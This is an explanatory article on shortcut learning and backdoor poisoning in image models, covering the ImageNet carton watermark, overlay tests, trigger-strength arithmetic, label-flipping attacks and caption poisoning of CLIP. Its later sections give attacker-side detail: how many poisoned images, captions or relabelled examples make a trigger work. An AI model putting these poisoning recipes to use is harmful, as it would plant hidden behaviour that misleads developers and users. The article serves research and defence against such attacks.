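
X-ray images often contain text or markers unrelated to disease. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which models that diagnose COVID-19 became much less accurate once the researchers removed cues such as hospital tags.

Early in the pandemic, developers had few COVID-19 images and combined them with older collections. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues recreated this situation in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). They combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a newer collection drawn from several sources. They used PubMedCLIP, a model already trained on medical images, to turn each X-ray into a list of features, and trained a small classifier on those features.

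The classifier reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every image from the older collection correctly. In the newer collection, which included patients with and without COVID-19, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without the disease. A developer who looked only at the overall accuracy would have missed this.

Kauffmann and colleagues then calculated which parts of two X-rays made their features similar. In the pairs of COVID-19 images they show, the similarity came from text that appeared in both. PubMedCLIP had probably learned to detect text before this task, because text in a picture helps a model match the picture with its caption. The classifier's developers could therefore have inherited the problem. But the two collections also differ in age and origin, so the error rates alone do not show how much of the problem was due to text.

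### How an accident differs from a planted backdoor

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language. The paper compares accidental artifacts with planted backdoors. Both teach the model a rule that it applies to many pictures, so anyone who knows the mark can use it on a new picture.

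Accidental marks differ from those in relabelled attacks mainly in what else the marked training pictures contain. In a relabelled attack, the mark is the only clue that fits the label. An accidental mark nearly always appears with real evidence for the class, such as a horse next to the copyright tag, so Anders and colleagues expect it to influence the model much less.

In this respect, an accidental mark is more like a clean-label attack. When Turner and colleagues marked a quarter of a class without making the content of those pictures harder to learn, their trigger rarely worked. The horse tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures. But an accidental mark can appear on most of a class, and an attacker who supplies only a few pictures could not mark that many.

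A planted backdoor also leaves the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged, whereas a model that has learned to associate an accidental mark with a class may do badly on pictures of that class without the mark. The Fisher vector classifier failed on the horse picture once the tag was gone. PASCAL's test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so they did not expose this weakness.

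Anders and colleagues report that accidental artifacts are harder to detect than planted ones. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues looks for pictures that do not fit their class, but a picture of a horse with a copyright tag still fits the horse class. However, a developer can look for the marked pictures in the training set, while an attacker's pictures may no longer be there after training. The developer also has to decide what counts as an artifact. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the horse classifier also relied on the hurdles at riding competitions, which some people might consider a reasonable clue.

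### Chinese watermarks on pictures of cartons

Li and colleagues found that many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class, for cardboard boxes, have Chinese text across the middle naming a carton factory or a contact person there. They suspect that the pictures were already watermarked on the web. None of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has such a watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 48% of these pictures correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

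It is hard to tell from a map of pixel contributions whether a model relies on the watermark, because the watermark lies on top of the carton. If the map highlights the middle of the picture, the model could be using the watermark or the carton. Li and colleagues therefore built a new test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a watermark to all 50,000 validation pictures.

Li and colleagues' watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in white characters at about 50% opacity. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each character is about 36 pixels wide, so the six characters span nearly the whole width. Their published code adds the text after resizing and cropping, which makes little difference for a mark in the middle.

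The watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average model in the study lost 10.7 percentage points. The table also gives the change in the mean probability of "carton" over all validation pictures and the change in accuracy on the 50 carton pictures. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without the mark | Change in accuracy | Change in mean probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy on carton pictures |
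|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 | +1.92 | +22 |
| ViT-L/16, a transformer | 79.6% | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, original training data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +0.03 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |
| Average of the models tested | 78.6% | −10.7 | +1.74 | +26.7 |

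The CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet's labels. They classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with similar watermarks in LAION, a collection of web images and captions used to train some of these models. They conclude that CLIP learned the shortcut from web data.

Augmentation affected the result, as it did for planted triggers. ResNet-50 lost 18.6 points when trained with mixup and 14.8 with CutMix. But CutMix did not help when Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, which lost 25.8 points with CutMix and 25.4 without it. This suggests that CutMix mainly changes what the earlier layers learn, although the fully trained models may also have differed in other training settings.

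Training a model to rely less on texture can make it rely more on watermarks. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings, a technique meant to make models use shapes instead. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on carton pictures by 52 points, more than it did for the ordinary model. The technique changes the surface of the box but often leaves the shape of the text visible.

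### How much of the loss is due to "carton"?

Adding the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points but raised the mean probability of "carton" by only 7.56 points, from 0.07% to 7.63%. The loss of accuracy therefore does not seem to come only from pictures switching to that class.

The mean probability doesn't show how many pictures switched to "carton", since a picture can switch at a probability of 90% or 40%. If the pictures that switched had an average probability of 70%, they would make up about 11% of all pictures, even if they accounted for the whole 7.63%. Roughly a quarter of them would have been wrong without the watermark too, if they were typical of the whole set, so switches to "carton" would explain about 8 of the 26.7 points. A lower average probability would allow more switches, but most of the loss probably has another cause. Counting the "carton" answers would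 show how much of the loss they explain.

The gap is far larger for CLIP. The original version lost 4.4 points while the mean probability of "carton" rose by 0.01, so confident switches to that class can explain little of the loss. The text may have hidden important parts of the pictures or made other classes more likely.

Li and colleagues also tried other texts on ResNet-50, which can serve as controls:

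| Text of the watermark | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy on carton pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.64 | +40 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.12 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.30 | +34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.79 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.39 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.54 | +4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.66 | +18 |

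Every text reduced accuracy, so Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters, not its content. But the size of the drop depended strongly on the text, with six simple Chinese characters lowering accuracy by 6 points and six complicated ones by nearly 27. Li and colleagues note that the complicated characters look more like the carton watermarks. The extra strokes also cover more of the picture, so either difference could explain the larger drop.

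The results within the carton class rest on only 50 pictures, so each picture counts for 2 percentage points. ResNet-50's gain of 40 points means that it classified 20 more pictures correctly with the watermark than without it. If no picture changed from correct to incorrect, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 26 to 54 points, which is imprecise but clearly above zero.

The original CLIP model's 12-point gain amounts to six pictures. If seven pictures became correct and one became incorrect, for instance, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The mean probability of "carton" on these pictures also rose by only 1.75 points. The same model gained nothing when Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test pictures, though that set has only ten pictures of cartons. ResNet-50 gained 70 points there, or seven pictures, and again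 lost about 26 points of overall accuracy. The evidence for the carton shortcut is strong for ResNet-50 but weak for the original CLIP model.

### Other classes that respond to Chinese text

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) examined whether the watermark affects other ImageNet classes. They tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, several versions of ResNet and DenseNet, and two transformers. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four marked copies of each of the remaining 998, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and Arabic numerals. Each mark was seven random symbols, placed at random but always fully visible.

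For each class, they compared the scores of marked and unmarked pictures using the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Suppose three unmarked pictures score 1, 2 and 3 for "carton", and three marked ones score 2.5, 4 and 5. The marked picture has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A score that is unrelated to the mark gives 0.5. An AUC of 0 means that every marked picture scores lower than every unmarked one. Such a score also reveals the mark, so Bykov and colleagues measured sensitivity as

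d = max(A, 1 − A)

where A is the AUC.

Chinese characters had much larger effects than the other scripts. The classes most sensitive to Latin letters, Hindi characters or numerals were those that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". But the classes most sensitive to Chinese characters, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", often had no natural connection to text, which suggests that the networks had learned an accidental link. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters.

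The watermark cannot make the model predict every one of these 285 classes. The AUC compares only the order of the scores. If the mark raises the score for "broom" from 1 to 3 in every picture, the AUC may be high, but a model that scores "dog" at 12 will still answer "dog". The measure d also counts scores that fall, so some of the sensitive classes may become less likely when the mark is present. Bykov and colleagues suggest that this widespread sensitivity could explain the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-W. This explanation fits the finding that "carton" probably accounts for less than half of ResNet-50's loss, but confirming it would require counting how many of the wrong answers went to each class.

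The sensitivity can also affect models for other tasks, because developers often keep the features of an ImageNet network and train only a new last layer. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 on Caltech-256, a collection of pictures in 256 classes, and left out the features that responded most strongly to Chinese characters. Leaving out 0.5% of the features considerably reduced the new classes' sensitivity to the characters, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. This repair requires a developer to know which mark to look for. Another repair is to add watermarks at random to training pictures of every class.

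### How to run an overlay test

An overlay test adds a suspected artifact to held-out images and measures how the predictions change. The experiments above suggest how to run one so that the result has a clear meaning.

1. Choose pictures that the model has not trained on, from classes other than the suspected target. Remove any that already contain the mark, as Bykov and colleagues did.
2. Copy the artifact from the training pictures as exactly as possible, and add it to each test picture before the software resizes and crops it.
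3. Make a second copy of each picture with a control mark of the same size and opacity in the same place. One way is to cut the artifact into small squares and shuffle them, which keeps the amount of ink but destroys the shape. If the artifact is text, also try different text in the same script, since the model may respond to any writing of that kind.
4. Repeat the test at several positions and opacities, including those in the training pictures, since a trigger can depend on both.
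5. For every class, count how many pictures the model assigns to it without a mark, with the control and with the artifact. The loss of accuracy alone does not show where the answers went.
6. Calculate the uncertainty from the changes in individual pictures, since the same pictures appear in each version of the test.

For the last step, let n be the number of pictures. Let a be the number that the model assigns to the suspected class only with the artifact, and b the number that it assigns there only with the control. The effect and its approximate standard error are

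effect = (a − b) / n

standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

In an invented example, a developer suspects that an animal classifier has learned to treat an agency's logo as a sign of foxes, and tests the classifier on 1,000 pictures of other animals.

| Opacity | "Fox" with the logo | "Fox" with the control | Accuracy with the logo | Accuracy with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no mark) | 1.2% | 1.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
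| 20% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| 100% | 15.8% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 82.5% |

At 60% opacity, the logo reduces accuracy by 12 points and the control reduces it by 3, so about 9 points of the loss are specific to the logo. The model answers "fox" for 95 pictures with the logo and 20 with the control. Fifteen pictures are in both groups, which leaves 80 that get "fox" only with the logo (a) and 5 only with the control (b). The logo's effect on "fox" answers is therefore 75/1,000, or 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. The 95% interval runs from about 5.8 to 9.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the effect.

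The attack success rate at this opacity is 9.5%, including pictures the model would have called "fox" anyway. An attacker would find this trigger unreliable, but the developer still has a reason to remove the logo from the training data. If the effect disappeared when the developer moved the logo from the lower right to the upper left, the model would have learned the logo in a particular place.

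A developer with no particular target class has to check every class. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 could appear sensitive by chance. To avoid this, the developer can use half of the pictures to find suspicious classes and the other half to test only those. Even if none of 1,000 pictures switches to a class, the true rate of switching could still be as high as about 0.3%. With 50 pictures, it could be as high as about 6%.

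The overlay test can show that a mark changes a model's answers, but not whether somebody planted the mark. To find that out, the developer has to examine the training pictures that contain it, especially whether their labels are correct and where they came from.

### Tests on newer models

Kauffmann and colleagues noticed that CLIP's features for two pictures of garbage trucks were similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained on pictures without captions, relied on the truck itself in the same two pictures. Training can therefore determine whether a model uses a logo, even when the pictures in the final task are the same. Kauffmann and colleagues then ran an overlay test on eight ImageNet classes of trucks. Adding a logo to every test picture lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%.

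*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) compares a network's predictions on clean pictures with its predictions on the same pictures after adding a watermark. The watermark consistently moved the predictions towards the class "rook", which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, tested features from CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, a model from 2025 that, like CLIP, learned from pictures and text. They used ten ImageNet classes with 50 test pictures each. Their watermarks were the names of the classes, and they trained a small classifier on pictures marked with the correct name to make it more sensitive to the text. They then added the name of a wrong class to the test pictures and reported two combinations with large losses:

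| Pictures and watermark | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats marked "husky" | −42 points | −16 points | 0 |
| Goldfish marked "church" | −24 points | −12 points | 0 |

DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that it therefore never learned to use text as a clue. Its result is also a partial control, because it shows that the word left enough of the cat visible for at least one model to recognise it.

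These losses overstate the typical effect because the researchers selected them from 90 combinations of a class and a wrong name. Each class has 50 pictures, and CLIP's loss on cats is a difference of 21. The experiment differs from the carton case because the researchers taught the classifiers to associate each word with its class. It shows that features from a 2025 model can still make a classifier vulnerable to visible text, but it doesn't test whether newer models have learned the carton watermark from the web.

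## Why an artifact found across many classes is a weaker trigger, studied from 2020

The carton watermark and the horse tag became shortcuts because each was concentrated in one class. Many other marks, such as the logo of a large stock-photo agency, appear on pictures of almost everything. A mark that is equally common in every class does not help a model predict the label, because it does not change the odds of any label.

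To measure this, a developer can count the training images that contain the artifact and work out what share of them carry the target label. This share is P(target | artifact), the probability of the target label given the artifact. Comparing it with the base rate P(target), the target's share of all training images, gives

ratio = P(target | artifact) / P(target)

The ratio measures how much more common the artifact is in the target class than in the whole training set. A ratio of 1 means that the artifact gives no information about the target label.

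### Counting a common watermark

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 classes with 1,300 images each, roughly the size of ImageNet, an agency's watermark appears on 1% of the images in every class, or 13 per class and 13,000 in all. If an attacker adds 300 watermarked images with the target label, the watermark appears on 13,300 images, of which 313 have that label, so P(target | watermark) is about 2.4%. If the attacker had used a mark found nowhere else, this probability would be 100%.

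| Mark | Images the attacker adds | Marked images with the target label | All marked images | P(target given the mark) | Ratio to the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common watermark | 0 | 13 | 13,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Common watermark | 300 | 313 | 13,300 | 2.4% | 19 |
| Common watermark | 12,974 | 12,987 | 25,974 | 50% | 46 |
| New mark | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100% | 813 |

To reach a probability of 50% with the common watermark, the attacker has to add about 12,970 images. That would make the target class eleven times as large as any other, which would be hard for a developer to miss. A clean-label attacker, who can only stamp the target class's own images, reaches just 9.1% by stamping all 1,300 of them.

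Training arrives at these figures because an image with the target label pushes the target's score up by 1 − p, where p is the target's current probability, and an image with any other label pushes it down by p. If the watermark were the only cue, the pushes would balance when

313 × (1 − p) = 12,987 × p

which gives p = 2.4%. The correctly labelled images hardly resist while p is close to zero, but they resist more and more as it grows. With a new mark there are no images on the right-hand side, so p can rise almost to 1.

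At test time, the trigger also has to outweigh the content of the picture. Suppose the 300 added images really show the target class, so that the watermark is on 19.6% of that class's images and 1% of every other class's. If the model treats the watermark as evidence separate from the rest of the picture, the watermark multiplies the odds of the target by about 20. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 98% and the target 0.01% would raise the target to about 0.2% and still answer "cat".

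Even if an attacker got a common mark to work as a trigger, about 1% of ordinary pictures would set off the backdoor by accident, and users would keep finding the same wrong answer on watermarked pictures.

### Combinations of cues

The calculation treats the watermark as a single cue, but a network can learn combinations. If all 300 of the attacker's images show foxes, the training set contains 300 watermarked foxes with the target label and only 13 with the label "fox". A watermarked fox then has a 96% probability of carrying the target label. The attacker gets a backdoor that works on foxes and perhaps on similar animals. If the attacker instead spread the 300 images over the other 999 classes, each class would also contain 13 correctly labelled watermarked images. The attacker could also use a rarer mark, such as the common logo in an unusual colour.

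Li and colleagues, who discovered the carton watermark, measured the effect of combined cues on an artificial dataset called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car in the middle and another object pasted on the right, and the model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as vans. In training, 95% of the city cars had a city background and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant. The country cars mostly had country roads and farm animals. A ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the same mixture. Its accuracy fell by 11.2 points when only the object didn't match the car, 15.3 points when only the background didn't, and 69.2 points when neither did, far more than the first two drops combined. A developer who tests one mark at a time can therefore underestimate its effect alongside another cue.

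The calculation also covers only one target class, while an unevenly spread mark can be evidence for several. Suppose the watermark appears only in ten classes of household goods, on 20% of the images in each. Given the watermark, each of these classes has a probability of 10%, which is 100 times the base rate. The watermark can't distinguish between the ten classes, but it can tip the classification of an ambiguous image towards the group. This may partly explain why Bykov and colleagues found so many ImageNet classes that respond to Chinese characters.

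### Correctly labelled photographs of similar objects

In a 2020 study of face recognition, Wenger and colleagues tested an attacker who supplied the photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the training set. The attacker put the trigger in a quarter of these photographs and labelled that quarter as one of the other 65 people, all public figures. The success rate was 100% for sunglasses, 98% for a bandana and 97% to 99% for the tattoos, but only 85% for coloured dots and 68% for white tape. The attacker had no control over the public figures' photographs, but presumably few of them showed a bandana or face tattoo, so few could contradict the false labels.

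Everyday objects resemble one another, so the researchers also measured how often the wrong object activated the backdoor. They photographed their volunteers with 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves, masks and jewellery. When the bandana was the trigger, more than half of these accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time.

Sunglasses were a much more selective trigger. The 26 accessories activated that backdoor 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. Wenger and colleagues traced this to three volunteers who wore ordinary eyeglasses in the clean training photographs, which kept models from treating every pair of glasses as a sign of the target person. After the researchers removed the three volunteers and trained new models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories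 rose above 50%.

Removing the volunteers also reduced the number of classes from ten to seven, which makes the task easier and may have changed what the models learned. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled each photograph with the right name, and retrained the bandana models. The 26 accessories then set off the backdoor much less often, but still did sometimes.

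These experiments measured false activations, so they do not show that the trigger became weaker. An attacker might welcome the result, because a backdoor that responds to one particular bandana is harder to discover by accident. A model that can tell two bandanas apart can learn a different rule for each, so correctly labelled images weaken a trigger only to the extent that the model treats the mark in them as the same as the trigger.

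*Neural Cleanse* provides more direct evidence. It repaired backdoored models by training them on correctly labelled images with a reconstructed trigger, and this weakened the original trigger. Including correctly labelled images with the trigger in the training set from the start can also greatly reduce the attack success rate, as Qi, Xie and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), a study of attacks designed to evade detectors.

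### Adding watermarks to every class

A developer who knows what kind of mark to expect can deliberately add it to many images. If the developer in the earlier example stamped the attacker's new mark on a random half of the 1.3 million original images, about 650,000 correctly labelled images would have it. The attacker's 300 images would then raise P(target | mark) to 0.15%, slightly above the base rate of 0.12%.

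Li and colleagues tried this against the carton watermark, which nobody had planted. They overlaid random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters on ImageNet training images of every class. The number, size and position of the characters varied, so the training marks were not copies of the one in ImageNet-W, their watermarked test set. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50.

The table compares this with two other kinds of augmentation, which replace the textures or the backgrounds of the training images. The background column gives the drop in accuracy when an object appears on a background from a random class instead of its own class. All changes are in percentage points.

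| Training of the last layer | Accuracy on clean images | Change with the watermark | Change on carton images with the watermark | Change with a random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.39% | −25.40 | +30 | −5.19 |
| Watermarks added | 76.32% | −5.78 | +14 | −5.34 |
| Textures replaced | 75.94% | −25.93 | +36 | −5.66 |
| Backgrounds replaced | 76.03% | −25.01 | +36 | −4.67 |
| Separate last layers | 76.25% | −6.18 | +10 | −3.82 |

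Adding watermarks removed more than three quarters of the loss and barely reduced clean accuracy. Part of the remaining 5.78 points may come from the characters covering the object, which this kind of training cannot prevent.

The gain on cartons fell by only about half, from 15 of the 50 test pictures to 7. The conditional probability alone would predict a larger fall. Suppose 30% of the carton images had a watermark to begin with, no other class had any, and the researchers added one to half of all images. About 65% of cartons and 50% of everything else would have a watermark, so watermarks would be only 1.3 times as common on cartons. The model may still distinguish the real carton watermarks from the random text, since the real ones run across the middle of the picture. The fixed earlier layers could also have mixed the features of the text with those of the box, and retraining the last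 layer cannot separate them.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues warn that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. In this case the side effect was tiny. The loss from a random background grew by 0.15 points, and the model's dependence on texture stayed about the same. The evidence that the other two augmentations made the watermark problem worse is also weak. Their gain on cartons was 36 points instead of 30, a difference of three pictures, and replacing the backgrounds slightly reduced the overall loss from the watermark.

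The side effects were much larger on UrbanCars. One method discards training images until each class has equally many city and country objects, so that the object no longer predicts the label. The loss from a mismatched object disappeared, but the loss from a mismatched background rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Some of this increase is probably due to a shortage of data, since the method leaves only about 800 of the 8,000 training images. However, a method that reweights the images instead of discarding them also raised the loss, to 31.4 points. In UrbanCars the background predicts the label just as well as the object does, so a model that can no longer use the object can use the background as a shortcut instead.

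Li and colleagues dealt with several shortcuts at once by training a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation, plus one on unaltered images. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a test picture contains and gives more weight to the matching layer. This reduced the losses from both watermarks and backgrounds (last row of the table), but the developer must know in advance which kinds of shortcut to look for.

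### Attackers who can change the labels

A common watermark is a weak trigger because thousands of watermarked images have correct labels. An attacker who can change those labels, such as a labelling contractor, can use the images as poison without editing them. In the example with 1,000 classes, relabelling 6,487 watermarked images raises P(target | watermark) to 50%. This takes half as many images as adding new ones, because each changed label adds an example for the target and removes one against it. Relabelling all 12,987 raises the probability to 100% and changes only 1% of the training set.

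In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used everyday objects as triggers. Taking new photographs for the earlier face-recognition study had required months, so they searched existing image collections instead. They linked two objects if they often appeared in the same picture. The best candidates were objects with many strong links, such as jeans, which appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards. The researchers excluded people and body parts because these are so common that they would set off the backdoor by accident.

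For each trigger, the researchers then picked classes that rarely appear together. If many of the pictures with jeans showed a guitar and a motorcycle, the model might link one of these objects, rather than the jeans, to the target. When the researchers skipped this step on Open Images, a collection whose labels name all the objects in each picture, clean accuracy was 58% instead of 72%.

The finished training sets usually had ten classes, and a fifth of the images were relabelled pictures. On Open Images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 79% to 72%. On ImageNet, it succeeded 58% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 81% to 70%. A backdoor triggered by a bright emoji sticker was more effective, working 84% of the time at the same poisoning rate, with a clean accuracy of 89%. The sticker was tested on a smaller and tidier dataset, but it is plausible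 that a sticker that always looks the same is easier to learn than jeans of every cut and colour.

None of the clean images in these training sets contained the trigger, so there were no correctly labelled images of jeans to counteract the false labels, although the original collections have plenty. The experiment therefore shows that a common object can be a trigger once an attacker has removed or relabelled the correctly labelled examples, but not what happens if some of them remain.

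*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that changes only labels. In one example, the attacker relabels pictures taken on cloudy days as the target class. If there are more cloudy pictures than the attacker can relabel, the rest keep their correct labels and weaken the link between clouds and the target class. If there are very few, the model may just memorise them. Ideally, the number of pictures with the feature exactly matches the number of labels the attacker can change.

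The attacker can't control how many images already contain a visible mark, so the attack uses a feature whose frequency the attacker can set. This feature is a weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom right corner of each image, an area of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The attacker ranks the images by this score and labels the top 5% as the target class. That is 2,500 images, of which about 250 would belong to the target class anyway. If the attacker could change only half of the other labels, about 55% of the high-scoring images would have the target label instead of 100%.

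At test time, some pictures have a high score by chance. The attacker can also give other pictures a high score by slightly changing the pixels in the corner. The table shows how often the model assigned each kind to the target class:

| Dataset and model | Pictures with a naturally high score | Pictures the attacker altered |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |
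| MNIST, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |

Before training, the rates were about 10%. When the attacker relabelled only 2% of the CIFAR-10 images, most of the altered pictures did not activate the backdoor in ResNet20. A person could not notice the score, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a logo would work. According to the paper, heavier augmentation would probably disrupt the attack, since the score depends on a few pixels in one corner.

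An attacker who controls only some of the labels again faces the original difficulty, because the other watermarked images keep their honest labels. In the watermark example, a contractor who receives a random tenth of the images can relabel about 1,300 watermarked ones, which brings P(target | watermark) to 10%. A common mark is a weak trigger only while the honest labels stay in place, and a developer can protect them by dividing the images at random among several independent labellers. A developer can also compare the rate of label errors in images with and without a familiar mark. If someone has relabelled all the watermarked images, nearly all of their labels are wrong, even though the errors are only 1% of the dataset and come from every class. This check would not expose the attack on corner pixels unless the developer happened to group the images by the attacker's secret score.

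## Poisoned and accidental triggers in web-scale image data, from 2021

Most of the models discussed so far learned from images that people had sorted into a fixed list of classes. Labelling millions of images is expensive, so developers also train on images from the web, using the text beside each image or no text at all. Nobody checks most of these images before training, and anyone who posts images online may end up supplying training data.

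### How a caption takes the place of a label

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity between a picture and a caption is high if their lists point in nearly the same direction. Training is contrastive, which means that it pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The training code takes a batch of pictures with their captions, for instance 1,024 pairs, and computes for each picture j

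loss = −log [ exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ/τ) ]

Here sⱼₖ is the similarity between picture j and caption k, and τ controls how much a difference in similarity counts. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the pictures.

The fraction in brackets is a probability. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other two. With τ = 0.1, the three exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so the picture's own caption gets a probability of 79%. Each batch is therefore a classification task in which the captions are the classes.

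A false caption works much like a false label. If an attacker pairs a marked picture of a cat with a caption about a banana, the model at first gives that caption a low probability p. Training pushes the model towards the caption in proportion to 1 − p, as in a relabelled attack, so the push is strong. An attacker who posts pictures on the web can usually write the captions as well.

Once CLIP is trained, a user can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. A user can also keep only the image encoder and train a small classifier on its output.

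### 300 poisoned images in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study such attacks on models that learn from pictures and captions. They pointed out that CLIP, unlike an ordinary classifier, can fit a false pair by changing its text encoder instead of its image encoder, so that it still represents the marked picture correctly. They solved this by using many different captions that all mention the target class, because it is easier for the model to change its representation of the mark than of all these captions.

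To get the captions, they searched the training data for the name of the target class. For "basketball", this also returned a caption about a hoop with no net outside a house, but most of the captions were suitable.

"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" tests attacks on CLIP models trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million web images with captions. In the simpler attack, the attacker adds copies of one picture with false captions to the training data so that the model misclassifies that picture. With just three copies, the attack succeeded in 40% of the 32 models, on a task with 1,000 possible classes. This attack plants no trigger, because it affects only the one picture.

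For the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch in the upper left corner of various 224-by-224-pixel pictures, covering about 0.5% of each. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on clean pictures. Small classifiers trained on the image encoder's output sometimes resisted a backdoor that worked in zero-shot classification, and Carlini and Terzis did not establish why.

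Each model took about 100 hours of processor time, so further tests used a measure that varies less from model to model. Two random pictures had a similarity of about 0.1, but in a backdoored model, two random pictures with the patch had a similarity of 0.78. The measure divides this increase by the normal spread in similarity between pictures, and here it was about 5.

With 75 poisoned images, a patch in a fixed corner scored 2.5, while a patch at random positions scored almost zero. With more than about 300 poisoned images, placing it randomly worked much better than using a fixed corner, and the patch then worked anywhere in the test image. This agrees with the earlier experiments on moving marks.

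With 75 poisoned images, the attack failed with a patch of 2 by 2 pixels but began to work with one of 4 by 4 pixels, about 0.03% of the picture. The score rose with patch size up to 16 by 16 pixels, but a patch of 32 by 32 pixels was no better and possibly worse.

Larger models were easier to attack. A model with one million weights never learned the backdoor. With five million weights the score varied between 0.3 and 5.4, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. This trend is a reason for concern about bigger models, but the experiment tested only small ones.

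Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reproduced the backdoor in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. With a patch on 0.01% of the images, their attack succeeded 100% of the time, twice as often as in the original study. Their poisoned captions had the form "a photo of a banana", which users also write for zero-shot classification. Carlini and Terzis had used ordinary captions, which may explain part of the difference.

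Huang and colleagues also tested a clean-label version, in which the attacker adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas. The attack poisoned 0.07% of the dataset, about 1,600 pictures, and succeeded 95% of the time when the image encoder was a convolutional network but only 19% of the time when it was a vision transformer. As with ordinary classifiers, the attacker needs more pictures when the captions are accurate.

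### Poisoning without captions

Some models learn from pictures alone. Developers commonly make two random crops of the same picture, change their colours, and train the model to give both crops similar representations. Some methods also train it to give different pictures dissimilar representations. Developers later add a small classifier, which needs far fewer labelled pictures.

Self-supervised learning uses no captions or labels that an attacker could falsify. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) therefore put the trigger on pictures of the target class itself, for example Rottweilers. They used 100 ImageNet classes and pasted a coloured 50-by-50-pixel square at random positions on half of the pictures of one class, which was about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the dataset. They then trained a classifier on the self-supervised model's features,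 using clean labelled pictures, and added the square to all 5,000 test pictures.

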